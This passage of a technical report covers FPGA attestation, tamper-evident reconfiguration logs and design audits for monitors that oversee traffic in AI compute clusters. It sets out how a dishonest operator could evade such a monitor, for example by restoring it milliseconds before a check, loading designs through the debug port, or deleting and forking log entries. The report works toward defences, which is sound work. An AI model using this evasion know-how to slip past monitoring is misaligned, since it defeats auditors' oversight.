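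An auditor could keep such a module on its own premises, where the operator can't edit the measurements. But the module stores whatever the chip sends, so the auditor still has to trust the software on the Arm cores. Mao and Chang also rely on a third party to enrol the chips, and they exclude physical attacks, which a hostile operator is well placed to carry out.

| Design | What checks the FPGA | What the auditor has to trust | Stage |
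|---|---|---|---|
| Altera's Secure Device Manager | A security processor in the chip | Altera's hardware, firmware and keys | On sale |
| Salus | An enclave on the server's processor | The FPGA maker, the enclave, and a loader that cannot read designs back | Prototype |
| Self-attestation | A circuit in the FPGA | A secret that only this circuit can use, or a lack of room for a copy | Research design |
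| Mao and Chang's virtual TPM | Software on the chip and on the user's computer | The enrolling party and the chip's protected software | Prototype |

For the running example, a security processor in the chip is the strongest of these options because it can measure both the shell and the monitor without help from the server. However, no one outside the manufacturer can easily examine the processor.

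### TNIC's protocol and its machine-checked proof

TNIC is a prototype trusted FPGA network card for servers that do not trust one another. It adds an authentication code and a counter to every message, so a server can't send conflicting statements to different partners unnoticed. For this to work, a remote party must first be sure that the card is genuine and runs the right design.

Giantsidi and colleagues assume that the manufacturer, the system designer and the vendor who supplies the card's design in TNIC all trust each other. The cloud provider, which holds the card, is not trusted.

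1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip.
2. The cloud provider loads encrypted firmware, which the chip decrypts with this key.
3. The firmware loads a small control program and creates a new key pair for this program on this device. It then uses the chip's key to sign the program's hash together with the new public key.
4. The vendor sends a nonce. The control program returns the signed hash and the nonce, and signs the whole reply with its new private key.
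5. The vendor checks that a genuine chip signed the right hash and that the nonce is fresh.
6. The two sides open an encrypted connection. The control program accepts only the vendor whose public key is built into it.
7. The vendor sends the card's bitstream and secret keys over this connection.

Unlike the running example, TNIC attests the loader before the design arrives, so the signed statement in step 4 covers the control program but not the bitstream that follows. The vendor can conclude that the right bitstream is running because it sent the bitstream itself and has verified the program that loads it. An auditor in the vendor's place could deliver the monitor directly to each card, but it would also gain sole control over what the card runs, which an operator is unlikely to accept.

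Giantsidi and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of steps that would violate a stated property. They modelled the start-up, the attestation, and the sending and receiving of messages. The main property of the attestation is

the vendor completes attestation with connection details c at time t<sub>i</sub> ⇒ the device completed it with the same c at some earlier time t<sub>j</sub> < t<sub>i</sub>.

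Tamarin found no sequence of events in which the vendor finishes the procedure wrongly believing that it has reached a valid card. It also confirmed that a card accepts only messages that an authentic card sent, and that the counters work as intended. Further checks covered the secrecy of private information and the consequences of stolen keys.

This is strong evidence about the protocol, because faults in such exchanges are easy to overlook. But the proof covers a model of the protocol, not the chip. The model would not show a programming mistake in the circuit that computes the authentication codes, a weak random-number generator, or a second route into the configuration memory. The proof also gives no reassurance to an auditor who doubts any of Giantsidi and colleagues' assumptions: that the package, the supply chain and the manufacturer are trustworthy, that nobody can break the cryptography,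 and that the vendor produced the bitstream with trusted tools.

### What a valid report leaves open

Even the proven property covers only the device's state at t<sub>j</sub>, and the operator might replace the monitor a second later. More frequent reports shorten the gap between checks. Checking 1,536 cards once a minute means verifying about 26 signatures a second, which an ordinary computer can do.

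Checks at random times may not reveal that the monitor is missing, because the operator doesn't have to answer at once. If the monitor were missing for one hour a day, 100 random checks would have a 98.6% chance of at least one falling within that hour. But if the monitor loads as fast as SCENIC's congestion-control module, the operator could receive the nonce, put the genuine monitor back in about 8 milliseconds, and only then pass the nonce to the chip. The auditor would receive a correct report a few milliseconds late, which is indistinguishable from ordinary network delay. The report therefore also needs to show whether anything was loaded since the last one, and this requires a protected record of every load.

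A report covers only what the chip measures. If the loader hashes the bitstreams that pass through it, a design that enters through the debug port leaves the stored hashes unchanged, and the report would still list the old monitor. The same happens if a scrubber rewrites the design from an altered "known-good" copy. The operator can also stop Coyote v2's packet sniffer or change the shell's packet rules without loading a bitstream, so the chip would have to include such settings in its report or make them impossible to change.

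Physical access also weakens the protection of the secrets the report depends on. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* describes how someone with specialised laboratory equipment could recover decrypted data from 7-series FPGAs whose designs decrypt partial bitstreams in the programmable logic. AMD recommends good physical security and keeping systems closed except for maintenance by authorised staff. In the running example, those staff work for the operator.

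A correct hash doesn't show that the design is sound. If the monitor's design failed to count a certain kind of packet, all 1,536 cards would still report the correct hash.

### Cisco's Secure Boot: a root of trust that administrators could rewrite

Attestation is only as reliable as the component that takes the first measurement, and such components have failed in well-documented cases. In May 2019, Red Balloon Security disclosed a flaw in the secure start-up system of many Cisco network devices, which uses an FPGA to help verify the device's software. Cisco (2019) confirmed that an attacker with administrator rights and access to the underlying operating system could write altered firmware to the FPGA. The attacker could then tamper with the verification and possibly start malicious software, or make the device unusable.

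CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) adds that the change would persist. Combined with a separate flaw in Cisco's IOS XE software, it might let a remote attacker bypass the secure start-up permanently and block later updates to the component. Schneier's *Thangrycat* quotes a press warning that a compromised component, which is supposed to report on the rest of the system, could falsely report that an update had succeeded.

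The flaw affected routers, switches, firewalls and voice modules. Tenable's *Thrangrycat* counted 53 bug numbers in Cisco's first list of affected products, and Cisco revised the list several times in the following months.

Cisco knew of no malicious use of the flaw. It said an attacker would need a separate exploit for each hardware platform, and it publicly disputed that the flaw affected its Trust Anchor module, the component Red Balloon had named. This dispute is secondary for an auditor because Cisco accepted that an attacker could interfere with the verification.

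Cisco offered no workaround for the flaw but planned software fixes for all affected platforms, some of them not due until January 2020. Most of the fixes required reprogramming a low-level component on site, and a failed attempt could mean the device needed new hardware. Red Balloon doubted that software could fully fix a flaw in the hardware design. Cisco's fixes presumably blocked the known attack, but they do not show that the underlying flaw was fully fixed.

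This case is close to the running example because Cisco's devices relied on a reconfigurable chip to check the software, and an administrator could change that chip. In an AI cluster, the administrator works for the operator, so the operator would already have the access such an attack requires and would need only an exploit for the particular device.

### Starbleed: a flaw that only new chips could remove

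A year later, Ender, Moradi and Paar found a design flaw in the encryption protecting the bitstreams of some widely used Xilinx FPGAs. In *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2020), they describe the result as a total loss of authenticity and confidentiality. An attacker could read a protected design, alter it or insert hidden circuits. The flaw, called Starbleed, affected the 7-series Spartan, Artix, Kintex and Virtex chips and the older Virtex-6. These made up a large part of the Xilinx FPGAs then in use, according to CASA's *Critical "StarBleed" Vulnerability in FPGA Chips Identified* (2020), an announcement from the researchers' institute in Bochum, Germany.

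The flaw is in the silicon, so no update can remove it, and only replacing the chip fixes it completely. Xilinx replied that the only proven attack needed close physical access, and that anyone with such access posed many other threats. eeNews Europe's *Starbleed vulnerability revealed in Xilinx FPGAs* reports that the company advised customers to add tamper protection. The researchers thought a remote attack might also be possible, and a dishonest operator would have physical access anyway.

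A flaw of this kind would undermine proof of which design is running, as well as the design's secrecy. In Salus, the secret key travels inside the encrypted bitstream. Anyone who could read the bitstream could copy the key into a different circuit, which would then answer every challenge correctly.

Xilinx's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips were not vulnerable to Starbleed, SecurityWeek reported, but they had a different weakness. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) warned that an attacker could load arbitrary bitstreams without causing an authentication error if the owner had switched on signature checks but had not made encryption compulsory. The owner can prevent this by burning a one-time fuse that forces the chip to accept only encrypted bitstreams. AMD adds that the encryption key needs no special protection if the design is not secret, as would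 be true of an openly published monitor.

An auditor of cards with these chips should therefore demand proof that the fuse is set, because a signed monitor and a correct public key are not enough. The older 100 Gb/s cards that SCENIC runs on are in the UltraScale+ family.

Someone could find a similar flaw in whatever chip the parties choose. If it were as serious as Starbleed, all 1,536 cards would lose their value as evidence at once, and replacing them could take months. The agreement should specify who would pay for the new cards and what other evidence the auditor would accept until they arrive.

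## Keeping a complete record of every reconfiguration

Attestation reports alone can't rule out that the operator removed the monitor between two reports. To rule that out, the auditor needs a reconfiguration log, a tamper-evident record of every bitstream that anybody loads. Public logs of web certificates already use some of the necessary techniques, and research prototypes have demonstrated others. The complete log described here for the running example is still a proposal.

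### What one entry has to hold

Suppose somebody replaces the monitor on card 417. The entry needs the following fields.

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | 32 | Ties the entry to card 417 |
| Region | 4 | Separates the monitor's region from the shell and other regions |
| Measurements of the old and new bitstreams | 64 | Identify what left the chip and what replaced it |
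| Counter | 8 | Fixes the entry's position in the log |
| Time | 8 | Allows comparison with the traffic records |
| Authorising signatures | 128 | Prove that operator and auditor both approved the load |
| Outcome | 4 | Separates completed loads from rejected and failed ones |
| Blind interval, in time and in bytes | 16 | Limits how much could have left the card unrecorded |
| The card's signature | 64 | Proves that the card made the entry |

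With 32-byte hashes and 64-byte signatures, these fields add up to 328 bytes. An allowance of 500 bytes leaves room for version numbers and formatting.

The old measurement matters because some bitstreams don't define a whole region. *FPGA-Patch* (2023), which protects encryption circuits by changing them regularly, describes partial bitstreams that contain only the differences between two versions. The circuit that results from such a file depends on what was in the region before, so the file's hash alone doesn't identify it. The simplest rule for a monitor's region is to accept only files that overwrite all of it.

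The time is the least reliable field, because the operator may be able to set the card's clock. The counter gives the order of the entries even if the clock is wrong, and someone outside the data centre can record when each entry arrives.

### Building the log

The log needs four things besides the entries.

1. A hash chain links the entries. After each entry, the card computes M(n) = H(M(n−1) || entry n), where H is a hash function, || means joining two pieces of data, and M(0) is a fixed starting value. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) uses the same construction. Anyone who changes, drops or reorders an entry also changes the last value, unless they can find two inputs with the same hash.
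2. A counter that can only rise numbers the entries. Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, reduced the trusted hardware for this to little more than a counter and a key. Their device ties each message to a new counter value and never ties a different message to the same value.
3. The card signs the latest counter and chain value together. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, call this signed pair an authenticator. It commits the card to the latest entry and to everything before it.
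4. Outside witnesses keep copies of the signed pairs, so that the operator cannot quietly return to an earlier state of the log.

A toy example shows what each part contributes. It replaces the real hash with M(n) = the remainder of (7 × M(n−1) + code) ÷ 97, where M(0) = 0 and each entry has an arbitrary code. This rule is not secure, but anyone can check it by hand.

| n | Entry for card 417 | Code | M(n) |
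|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-up load of the shell | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Monitor A goes into region 1 | 35 | 22 |
| 3 | An empty design replaces monitor A | 58 | 18 |
| 4 | Monitor A replaces the empty design | 81 | 13 |

A witness holds the card's signature on the pair (4, 13). The operator now wants to hide that the monitor was missing between entries 3 and 4.

If the operator deletes entry 3, the counter jumps from 2 to 4. The chain becomes 12, 22, 41, and 41 doesn't match the signed 13. If the operator swaps entries 3 and 4 to make loading the empty design look like a later, unrelated event, the chain becomes 12, 22, 41, 54, and 54 doesn't match 13 either.

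Deleting both entries is more dangerous. The shortened log ends at 22, a value that the card did sign, and it contains no error. The auditor can detect the deletion only by learning that the card has since reached entry 4, either from the witness or by sending the card a nonce and requesting its current counter. Levin and colleagues designed their device to report its counter without raising it.

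The operator could also keep two histories, one for the witness and another for the auditor. In the auditor's version, entry 3 is a harmless restart with code 20, which gives M(3) = 77. But the auditor will want the card's signature on (3, 77), and the card has already signed (3, 18). A card that works correctly won't sign both. A thief with the card's key could produce the second signature, and so could a card whose counter had gone back after a power cut. Once the auditor and witness compare their copies, the two signatures for number 3 prove that something is wrong.

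If the two copies have different counters, for example (3, 77) and (4, 13), the auditor asks for the entries that connect them. Haeberlen and colleagues explain that a device can connect every pair of values it has signed only if it has kept a single log.

### TNIC's counters, log and witnesses

The TNIC card applies these ideas to network messages. A circuit between the server's memory and the network computes the code for each outgoing message:

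code = HMAC(key, message || counter || device identity).

HMAC is a standard method of making a message authentication code from a hash function. Each connection has its own counters, and the receiving card accepts a message only if its code is correct and its counter is the next one expected. The card therefore detects missing, repeated or out-of-order messages.

Giantsidi and colleagues used this circuit to rebuild attested append-only memory, an older design that keeps a whole log in protected memory. Their version keeps the log in the server's ordinary memory, and the card supplies only the sequence numbers and codes. An operator can overwrite an entry there but can't compute a valid code for the new text. Before deleting old entries, the system records the log's new starting point and a nonce from the client, so a reader can tell an agreed deletion from a missing entry.

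They also rebuilt PeerReview, which detects misbehaviour instead of preventing it. Every machine logs the messages it sends and receives. A witness fetches new log entries, feeds the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the machine's software and compares the outputs. Any difference is evidence that the machine misbehaved. This works only if the software is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

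In the original PeerReview, witnesses also have to exchange the signed values they have collected, because a machine might keep a separate log for each partner. The number of these messages grows with the square of the number of witnesses. TNIC's counters prevent such conflicting statements, so witnesses don't need this exchange.

The measured costs vary a lot between operations.

| Operation | Cost | Measured on |
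|---|---|---|
| Computing one code | 23 microseconds, of which 16 are data transfer | FPGA card |
| Sending a message | 3 to 20 times the delay of the same kind of network circuit without codes | FPGA cards |
| Adding a log entry | 6.3 microseconds, compared with 1.3 in unprotected software | Emulation |
| Auditing by one witness | 17 microseconds, about a quarter of the total delay | Emulation |
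| Chip area for the code circuit | 2.6% of the look-up tables on a U280 | FPGA design |

Giantsidi and colleagues produced the emulated results on servers without FPGA cards, making the software wait as long as a card would have taken. The time for a log entry is close to 7 microseconds, which is what remains of the 23 microseconds without the data transfer, so a real system could be slower unless it does other work during the transfer. An Intel enclave that held the whole log added entries faster, in 2.6 microseconds, but reading them back was almost 70 times slower than with TNIC because the 9.3-gigabyte log did not fit into the enclave's protected memory. However, TNIC's reading time does not include checking the code, which takes about as long as making it.

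These delays don't matter for a reconfiguration log, because even a fast load takes 8 milliseconds. The size of the trusted part matters more. The code for TNIC's circuit is 2,114 lines long, while comparable systems that ran entirely in protected virtual machines depended on about 2.3 million lines, mostly from the operating system.

TNIC can't serve as the recorder without changes, though. Its circuit is part of the design loaded on the FPGA, so loading another design would erase it, along with its counters and keys. The recorder has to be somewhere a reload won't erase it.

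### Why an outside auditor needs a signature

A shared key works well within a group of TNIC cards. The keys stay inside the cards, so no owner can compute a code outside the card, and the device identity shows which card made each code. If card 12 forwards a message from card 417, card 13 can still check where the message came from.

An auditor without such a card can't check the code. Giving the auditor the key wouldn't help, because the operator could then claim that the auditor had forged a genuine entry. In Levin and colleagues' design, a user can ask a device that holds the key whether a code is valid, but if the operator owns that device, the auditor has to trust its answer.

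Signatures avoid both problems, because the auditor can check them without being able to make them. Giantsidi and colleagues use the same solution for their system's clients, whom they don't trust with the shared keys. Each card gets an extra key pair. Before replying to a client, the card checks the internal code and signs the message with its private key. A dishonest server could still send an old signed message, so the client checks that the reply refers to its own latest request. An auditor's nonce serves the same purpose.

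Shared keys are much faster than signatures, which matters for a card that handles millions of messages, but a card that records 20 loads a day can sign every entry. Signing also protects the operator, who can use the log to refute a false accusation.

### Recording every path and every event

The measures so far protect only entries that exist. If a load is never recorded, the chain, the counter and the signatures all remain valid. PeerReview can force machines to log their messages because the sender and receiver each require signed proof that the other has logged the message. Loading a bitstream involves no second party that could require this proof, so the hardware must block any load that bypasses the recorder.

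A complete record is difficult to keep because FPGAs accept bitstreams by several paths. The survey *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) notes that engineers often use the debug port or a USB connection to load bitstreams, so the debug port is in routine use as well as being open to attackers. *T-Edge* (2024) describes FPGAs in which an embedded processor loads the bitstream, whether it comes from the debug port, another interface or external storage. That processor can also carry out partial reconfiguration. If every path does go through it, it is the best place for the recorder.

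In other chips, reconfigurations don't all pass through one point. *Towards Runtime Customizable Trusted Execution Environment on FPGA-SoC* (2023) deals with chips that have one configuration port for software and another for circuits inside the FPGA. The normal tools for isolating parts of the chip could not restrict access to the software port. That required custom firmware for the chip's management unit and a loading service in the protected operating system. A recorder in that service would log only what came through the software port, so the designer would have to disable the port used by the circuits or record it separately. The auditor would also have to attest the custom firmware.

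Altera's security processor is a natural place for the recorder because it already controls configuration and survives a reload. But Altera develops and signs the processor's firmware, so an operator and auditor could not add a recorder on their own.

The recorder also has to cover events that nobody would call an update.

| Event | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Power loss | A start-up entry with a full load, numbered after the last entry before the loss |
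| Reset of a region | The region and the time, because the monitor's totals return to zero |
| Interrupted load | The intention to load, then a recovery entry after the restart |
| Repair of a flipped bit | The position of the frame and the result of the repair |
| New known-good copy for repairs | The copy's hash and both parties' signatures |
| Changed packet rule or enable signal | The old and new settings |
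| Replacement of the card | On the new card, the old card's identity and last chain value |

Power outages can help reveal missing log entries. *FPGA-Patch* explains that an FPGA needs a complete bitstream after power-up before it can take a partial one. If the data centre's power records show an outage on Tuesday and card 417's log doesn't show a complete bitstream being loaded that day, the log is incomplete.

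Power can also fail in the middle of a load, so the recorder should write one entry before the load starts and another when it ends. A first entry without a second then shows that the load was interrupted. The counter must be in memory that keeps its value without power, or the card could reuse old numbers. If the server crashes after the counter rises but before it stores the new entry, it leaves a gap even though no one tampered with the record. Levin and colleagues keep the device's most recent attestations in a small queue to help users recover from power failures, and the recorder could do the same.

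Logging every repair adds few entries if the scrubber rewrites only damaged frames. Keller and Wirthlin's estimate for Denver works out to one flipped bit about every five hours among 10,000 cards. A scrubber that rewrites everything on a schedule would add too many entries, so the recorder should instead log the hash of the known-good copy and a daily count of passes.

A broken card is an obvious excuse for a lost log. A broken card may be unable to sign a closing entry, and its reliable history then ends at the last pair held by a witness. The operator should have to keep broken cards for inspection, and the auditor should ask questions if cards fail more often than usual just before audits.

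### Replaying the log against a fresh report

Replaying a reconfiguration log is much simpler than replaying a server's messages, because the reference copy is little more than a table of regions and measurements. The auditor starts with the state at enrolment, applies each entry in order, and checks that each load had both signatures and used an approved design. The result should match a fresh attestation report. The report should also contain the current counter and chain value, so that the operator can't combine today's state with last week's log.

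In the four-entry example, the replay ends with monitor A in region 1. If the fresh report lists a different design there and the counter is still 4, somebody has loaded that design without going through the recorder. The auditor knows only that this happened after entry 4.

An entry's measurement of the old design can reveal an earlier reconfiguration that was not recorded. Suppose somebody used the debug port to load design X over monitor A, and the operator later loaded monitor B normally. The entry for B should give X as the old design, while replaying the record gives A. This works only if the recorder measures the region again just before the load. If it copies the old value from its own memory, it will write A, and the record will show no mismatch. Measuring the region again means reading the configuration memory, which Salus does not allow because it has to protect its key.

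The comparison misses an unrecorded change that the operator has undone. If someone replaces A with X through an open debug port and then restores A, the log and the report still agree. The monitor's traffic records can also provide evidence of the swap. An hour without the monitor would leave 3,600 one-second records missing, unless X can use the monitor's signing key to fake them. Even a swap within one second would reset the monitor's totals, so they would no longer match the network port's counter. An auditor should therefore check the traffic records and the reconfiguration log together.

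Some faults create no contradictions. For example, a recorder with a faulty design could understate every blind interval. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, an error nobody can detect without another station or a satellite image. A switch at the other end of the cable can provide a similar independent check on the number of bytes the recorder missed.

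The operator might also not answer. Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between exposing a machine, which requires proof of misbehaviour, and suspecting it because it has not replied. A later answer can clear the suspicion, since the auditor cannot tell a slow network from a refusal. For card 417, the parties need to agree on a deadline, perhaps an hour, after which the auditor treats the card's traffic as unmonitored. Without a deadline, an operator could hide misbehaviour by never replying.

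### Where to keep the record

The log is small. If each of 10,000 cards records 20 loads a day at 500 bytes an entry, the volume is

10,000 × 20 × 500 bytes = 100 MB a day,

or 36.5 GB a year. Separate entries before and after each load would double this. Twenty loads a day is generous for a monitor but plausible if the operator also swaps other functions. The traffic records of the same 10,000 cards would take up to 100 GB a day, a thousand times as much.

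The auditor may need the evidence for many years, and a future quantum computer might be able to forge the signatures in common use today. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers would address this risk but make the log larger. A Dilithium signature, for example, takes about 4.6 kilobytes at the highest security level. With three of these signatures per entry, the log would grow by about 2.8 GB a day, which is still manageable.

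The operator can store the entries, but someone else has to hold the signed chain values. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the records of AI agents on a blockchain, and contrasts this with AWS's CloudTrail, which protects its logs with hashes but requires customers to trust AWS as the operator. That trust fails when AWS is a party to the dispute.

The simplest solution is to send the values to a few named witnesses, such as the auditor, a university and a second regulator. At least one of them must be honest and keep its copies. PeerReview uses the participants themselves as witnesses, which makes sense when they have different owners. If a fraction φ of the possible witnesses is dishonest, the number of witnesses that each of N machines needs is

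w = ln(1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/N</sup>) ÷ ln φ,

where P is the accepted risk that any machine ends up with only dishonest ones. For 10,000 machines, φ = 10% and a risk of one in a million, this gives ten witnesses each. The formula is no help if the 10,000 cards act as one another's witnesses, because they all belong to the same operator and may all be dishonest together.

A transparency log replaces the chain with a Merkle tree. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, each record's hash becomes a leaf, and the log server hashes pairs of values repeatedly until a single value remains, the tree head. Changing any record changes the head. With a tree, unlike a chain, the server can prove that a record is present without sending all the others. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two for a log of 80 million events, about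 as many as the 10,000 cards would produce in a year. Proving that one event was in the log could take 800 MB with a chain and took 3 KB with the paper's tree. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could process a day's 200,000 entries in about two minutes.

The tree doesn't stop a dishonest log server from showing different heads to different people. Crosby and Wallach stress that auditors must collect heads from several sources and demand proof that each new head extends the old ones. If whoever controls the server knows that nobody will check a particular head, they can tamper with the entries it covers. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates, also allows a delay before an entry appears. According to *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015), a log server responds to a new certificate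 with a promise to add it within a set time. An auditor would have to wait that long before treating a missing entry as suspicious.

Publishing every entry could reveal when an operator updates its cards and which cards have an outdated monitor. Publishing hashes is enough. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a logging design for smart devices that sends only the hash and time of each entry to a notary. The notary builds one tree per period, such as an hour, and issues receipts. In the example, the operator could put the latest chain values of all 10,000 cards into an hourly tree and publish its 32-byte head. Proving that one card's value is in the tree would take 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

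A blockchain is a ledger that several computers keep jointly, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. Papalamprou, Fotos and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks*, built a prototype for FPGAs in mobile networks. An attestation server checks the software that loads the FPGA, then the customer's encrypted bitstream, and posts a signed result to a blockchain open only to approved members. It posts failures as well as successes, as an auditor would want. Posting times varied because the blockchain took longer to finalise some blocks than others.

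The prototype would not give the example's auditor a complete history. Papalamprou and colleagues assume that the attestation server is secure, and the ledger stores whatever that server sends. A load that bypassed the server would not be recorded. The company that runs the FPGAs also generates the private key that signs the attestation reports, so a dishonest company could sign a false report. The tests measured speed, with the ledger running on a virtual machine, and did not include an attempt to falsify the record.

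| | Named witnesses | Transparency log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | At least one witness | At least one auditor who compares tree heads | Enough of the ledger's members |
| Delay | One message | Up to the agreed limit | Until the ledger finalises the block |
| Main weakness | Witnesses may lose data or collude | Nobody may bother to check | More machinery, and entries are only as good as their source |
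| Stage | Research prototypes | Deployed for web certificates | Prototype for FPGAs |

Blockchains are most useful when many parties write to one ledger and must agree on the order. Here each card writes its own log, and its counter already fixes the order, so named witnesses are the better choice for the running example. Publishing a tree head every hour adds a safeguard against collusion.

Besides storing copies, the witnesses could sign a receipt for each intended load, and the loader could be set to start only after, say, two of three had signed. This would prevent an operator from making a load and cutting the network connection before the log entry reached the witnesses. The old monitor would keep running until the load started, so the wait would not lengthen the blind interval. However, an urgent repair would have to wait if two witnesses were offline.

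## Auditing the design and the tools behind a bitstream

Hashes and a complete log can prove that card 417 has run only the approved monitor since its installation, but not that the monitor is sound. Someone therefore has to examine the design before both parties sign it. Engineers have good methods for parts of this work, but most of these methods do not check the finished bitstream.

### From specification to bitstream

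The monitor in the running example starts as a specification of what it must count and hash. An engineer turns the specification into source code, often adding ready-made blocks from other suppliers. In the first step, synthesis, the design tools turn the code into a netlist, which lists the look-up tables and registers and how they connect. After placement and routing, the tools generate the bitstream. Errors and deliberate changes can enter at every step.

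| Step | Possible accident | Possible sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It omits a packet format that the card supports | One party negotiates an exception that hides traffic |
| Source code | The counter misses a packet that follows another too closely | A programmer adds a rule that skips marked packets |
| Bought-in blocks | The hash circuit mishandles an unusual length | A supplier hides a circuit in a block that nobody reads |
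| Synthesis | The tool removes a duplicated safety circuit | An altered tool adds logic that isn't in the source |
| Placement and routing | A signal arrives too late for the clock and causes occasional errors | An altered tool makes a chosen signal unreliable |
| Bitstream | A wrong setting lets outsiders read the design back | Someone edits the finished file |

Engineers call a hidden malicious circuit a hardware Trojan. *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a guide by the National Security Agency and several defence laboratories, sets out best practices for FPGAs at "level of assurance 1" in US military programmes. The guide is part of a series that also includes a catalogue of threats and a method for reviewing bought-in design blocks for Trojans, according to HSToday's *NSA Releases Series on Protecting DoD Microelectronics from Adversary Influence*.

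### Reading the source and rebuilding the bitstream

The source code is a sensible place to start an audit. If the monitor is about as small as TNIC's authentication circuit, a reviewer can read all of it, compare it with the specification, look for unapproved exceptions, and trace who can change each setting. Source review is less effective at finding subtle timing errors, and it is impossible for purchased blocks that the supplier delivers encrypted.

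The auditor then has to check that the file the operator loads was built from the reviewed code. The direct way is to run the same tools on that code and compare the hashes of the two files. A match shows that the file came from this code and that nobody edited it afterwards.

Vendor tools only partly allow auditors to check a bitstream by rebuilding it from source and comparing hashes. Altera's *Why do compilations from the same source not produce matching MD5 checksums* explains that .sof output files have contained timestamps since version 12.1 of the design software, so two builds of the same code produce .sof files with different hashes. Altera advises comparing MD5 checksums of the .pof or .rbf files instead, because these contain no timestamps. MD5 is adequate for catching mistakes, but attackers can make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an auditor should use SHA-256.

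Placement and routing are harder to repeat. The tools search very many possible layouts, and a starting number called the seed influences which one they find. In the support exchange *How to recreate a timing failure on two different machines*, a user of Altera's Quartus Pro 21.2 reported that a build failed its timing check on some days and passed on others. With the seed fixed, the build still passed reliably on the user's own machine, and the user asked how to get consistent results from both machines. The person who replied promised the same timing results only for an unchanged design in the same machine environment.

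A different hash on the auditor's computer therefore does not prove tampering. To avoid false alarms, the parties could keep a frozen copy of the whole build environment, including the operating system, tools, settings and seed. In the running example, the copy must also include the shell's finished layout, because the monitor's partial bitstream must connect to the shell's wires in exactly the right places. As in attestation, the parties should compare unencrypted files.

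Matching hashes do not verify the tools. If the vendor's software adds a hidden circuit to every build, the operator and the auditor will both get that circuit and the same hash.

### Open tools and comparing circuits

Open-source tools let an auditor inspect the software that generates the bitstream as well as the design. They work best for chips whose bitstream format outsiders have worked out, such as Lattice's small iCE40 FPGAs. The V80 in the running example depends on AMD's closed tools.

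The auditor can also check a closed tool's output without trusting the tool, by converting the bitstream back into a netlist and comparing it with the original design. An equivalence checker does this by searching for any input on which the two circuits behave differently. The comparison can expose logic that the tool has added, even though the two versions would never have the same hash. It can miss circuits that change no output, including those used in some of the electrical attacks described below.

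Commercial tools exist for part of this task. Graf (2025) presents one that tests whether a bitstream is equivalent to its physical netlist and another that keeps a tamper-evident record of each build step, but these claims come from the company that sells the tools. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed two decades of research on recovering designs from chips, FPGAs and netlists, and found the knowledge scattered across separate research communities. They say this makes the state of the art hard to assess, so an auditor shouldn't assume that anyone can recover a V80 design completely.

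### Simulation and formal proof

Simulation software calculates how a circuit responds to chosen inputs. The survey *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* describes how designers can simulate a circuit before synthesis, after synthesis, and after placement and routing. Running the same inputs at all three stages can reveal an error that a tool introduced between them. According to the survey, simulation and verification often take longer than writing the design.

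Simulation covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Suppose a Trojan makes the monitor skip packets that start with one secret 64-bit number. Even on the real card, with the smallest packets arriving every 3.4 nanoseconds, trying every number would take

2<sup>64</sup> × 3.4 nanoseconds ≈ 2,000 years.

A formal proof can cover all inputs at once. The engineer writes down properties that the circuit must always have, and a program either proves them or finds a case in which one fails. El-Hadedy did this for WADJET, the job-approval gate. This proof covers the circuit's Verilog source code, whereas the TNIC proof covers a model of a protocol.

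The program used induction, showing that each property holds after a reset and that, if it holds in one clock cycle, it holds in the next, whatever arrives on the bus. It proved 33 properties and 72 further checks on individual words in the gate's buffers in about 15 seconds. For example, the gate never starts releasing a job unless the cipher circuit has reported a valid tag, and nobody can alter a job while the gate is processing it. The proof also covers situations the hardware tests left out, such as a bus error halfway through a job.

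El-Hadedy replaced the cipher circuit with a black box that could produce any output. The proven properties therefore hold even if the cipher is faulty, but the proof doesn't show that the cipher computes tags correctly. The evidence that it does comes from standard test values and the hardware tests.

A proof is worthless if a broken circuit also satisfies its properties. To check for this, El-Hadedy put 12 faults into the source code one at a time, including one that released jobs without a valid tag, and the proof failed every time. A separate search confirmed that the gate could reach all six of its outcomes, so the properties were not true simply because the gate never did anything.

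The monitor in the running example would need properties such as these:

- Each outgoing packet raises the packet count by one and the byte total by the packet's length, even if two packets end in consecutive clock cycles.
- The totals fall only at a reset.
- Each packet either goes into the hash pipeline or raises the count of packets that the monitor failed to hash.
- No content of a packet can switch the monitor off.

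A monitor with the secret 64-bit rule would fail at least one of the four properties, because the proof covers every possible packet. But a Trojan that leaked the monitor's signing key would pass, since none of the properties concerns the key. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) describes the growing use of language models in this field, from analysing threats to writing properties. These models might help engineers think of missing properties, but the parties would still have to check that each one matches their agreement.

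El-Hadedy's proof covers only the source code, so a tool could still introduce a fault later. An equivalence check on the finished netlist would cover much of this gap. Outsiders also can't repeat the proof unless they are given the design files, which belong to a sponsored project and are not public. An auditor should insist on receiving the files and running the proof, which takes almost no effort once somebody has written the properties.

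### Planted test traffic

A sound design can still be useless on a particular card, for instance because the shell doesn't send it any packets. A planted test checks the installed monitor by having the server send known packets that the monitor must report. Published trials of this test on FPGA traffic monitors are hard to find, so the following procedure is a proposal.

1. The auditor prepares 1,000 packets with random payloads and a mixture of sizes and formats.
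2. The server on card 417 sends them at a time the auditor chooses, mixed with ordinary traffic. They go to a machine that the auditor controls, which confirms that they really left.
3. The monitor produces its signed one-second records.
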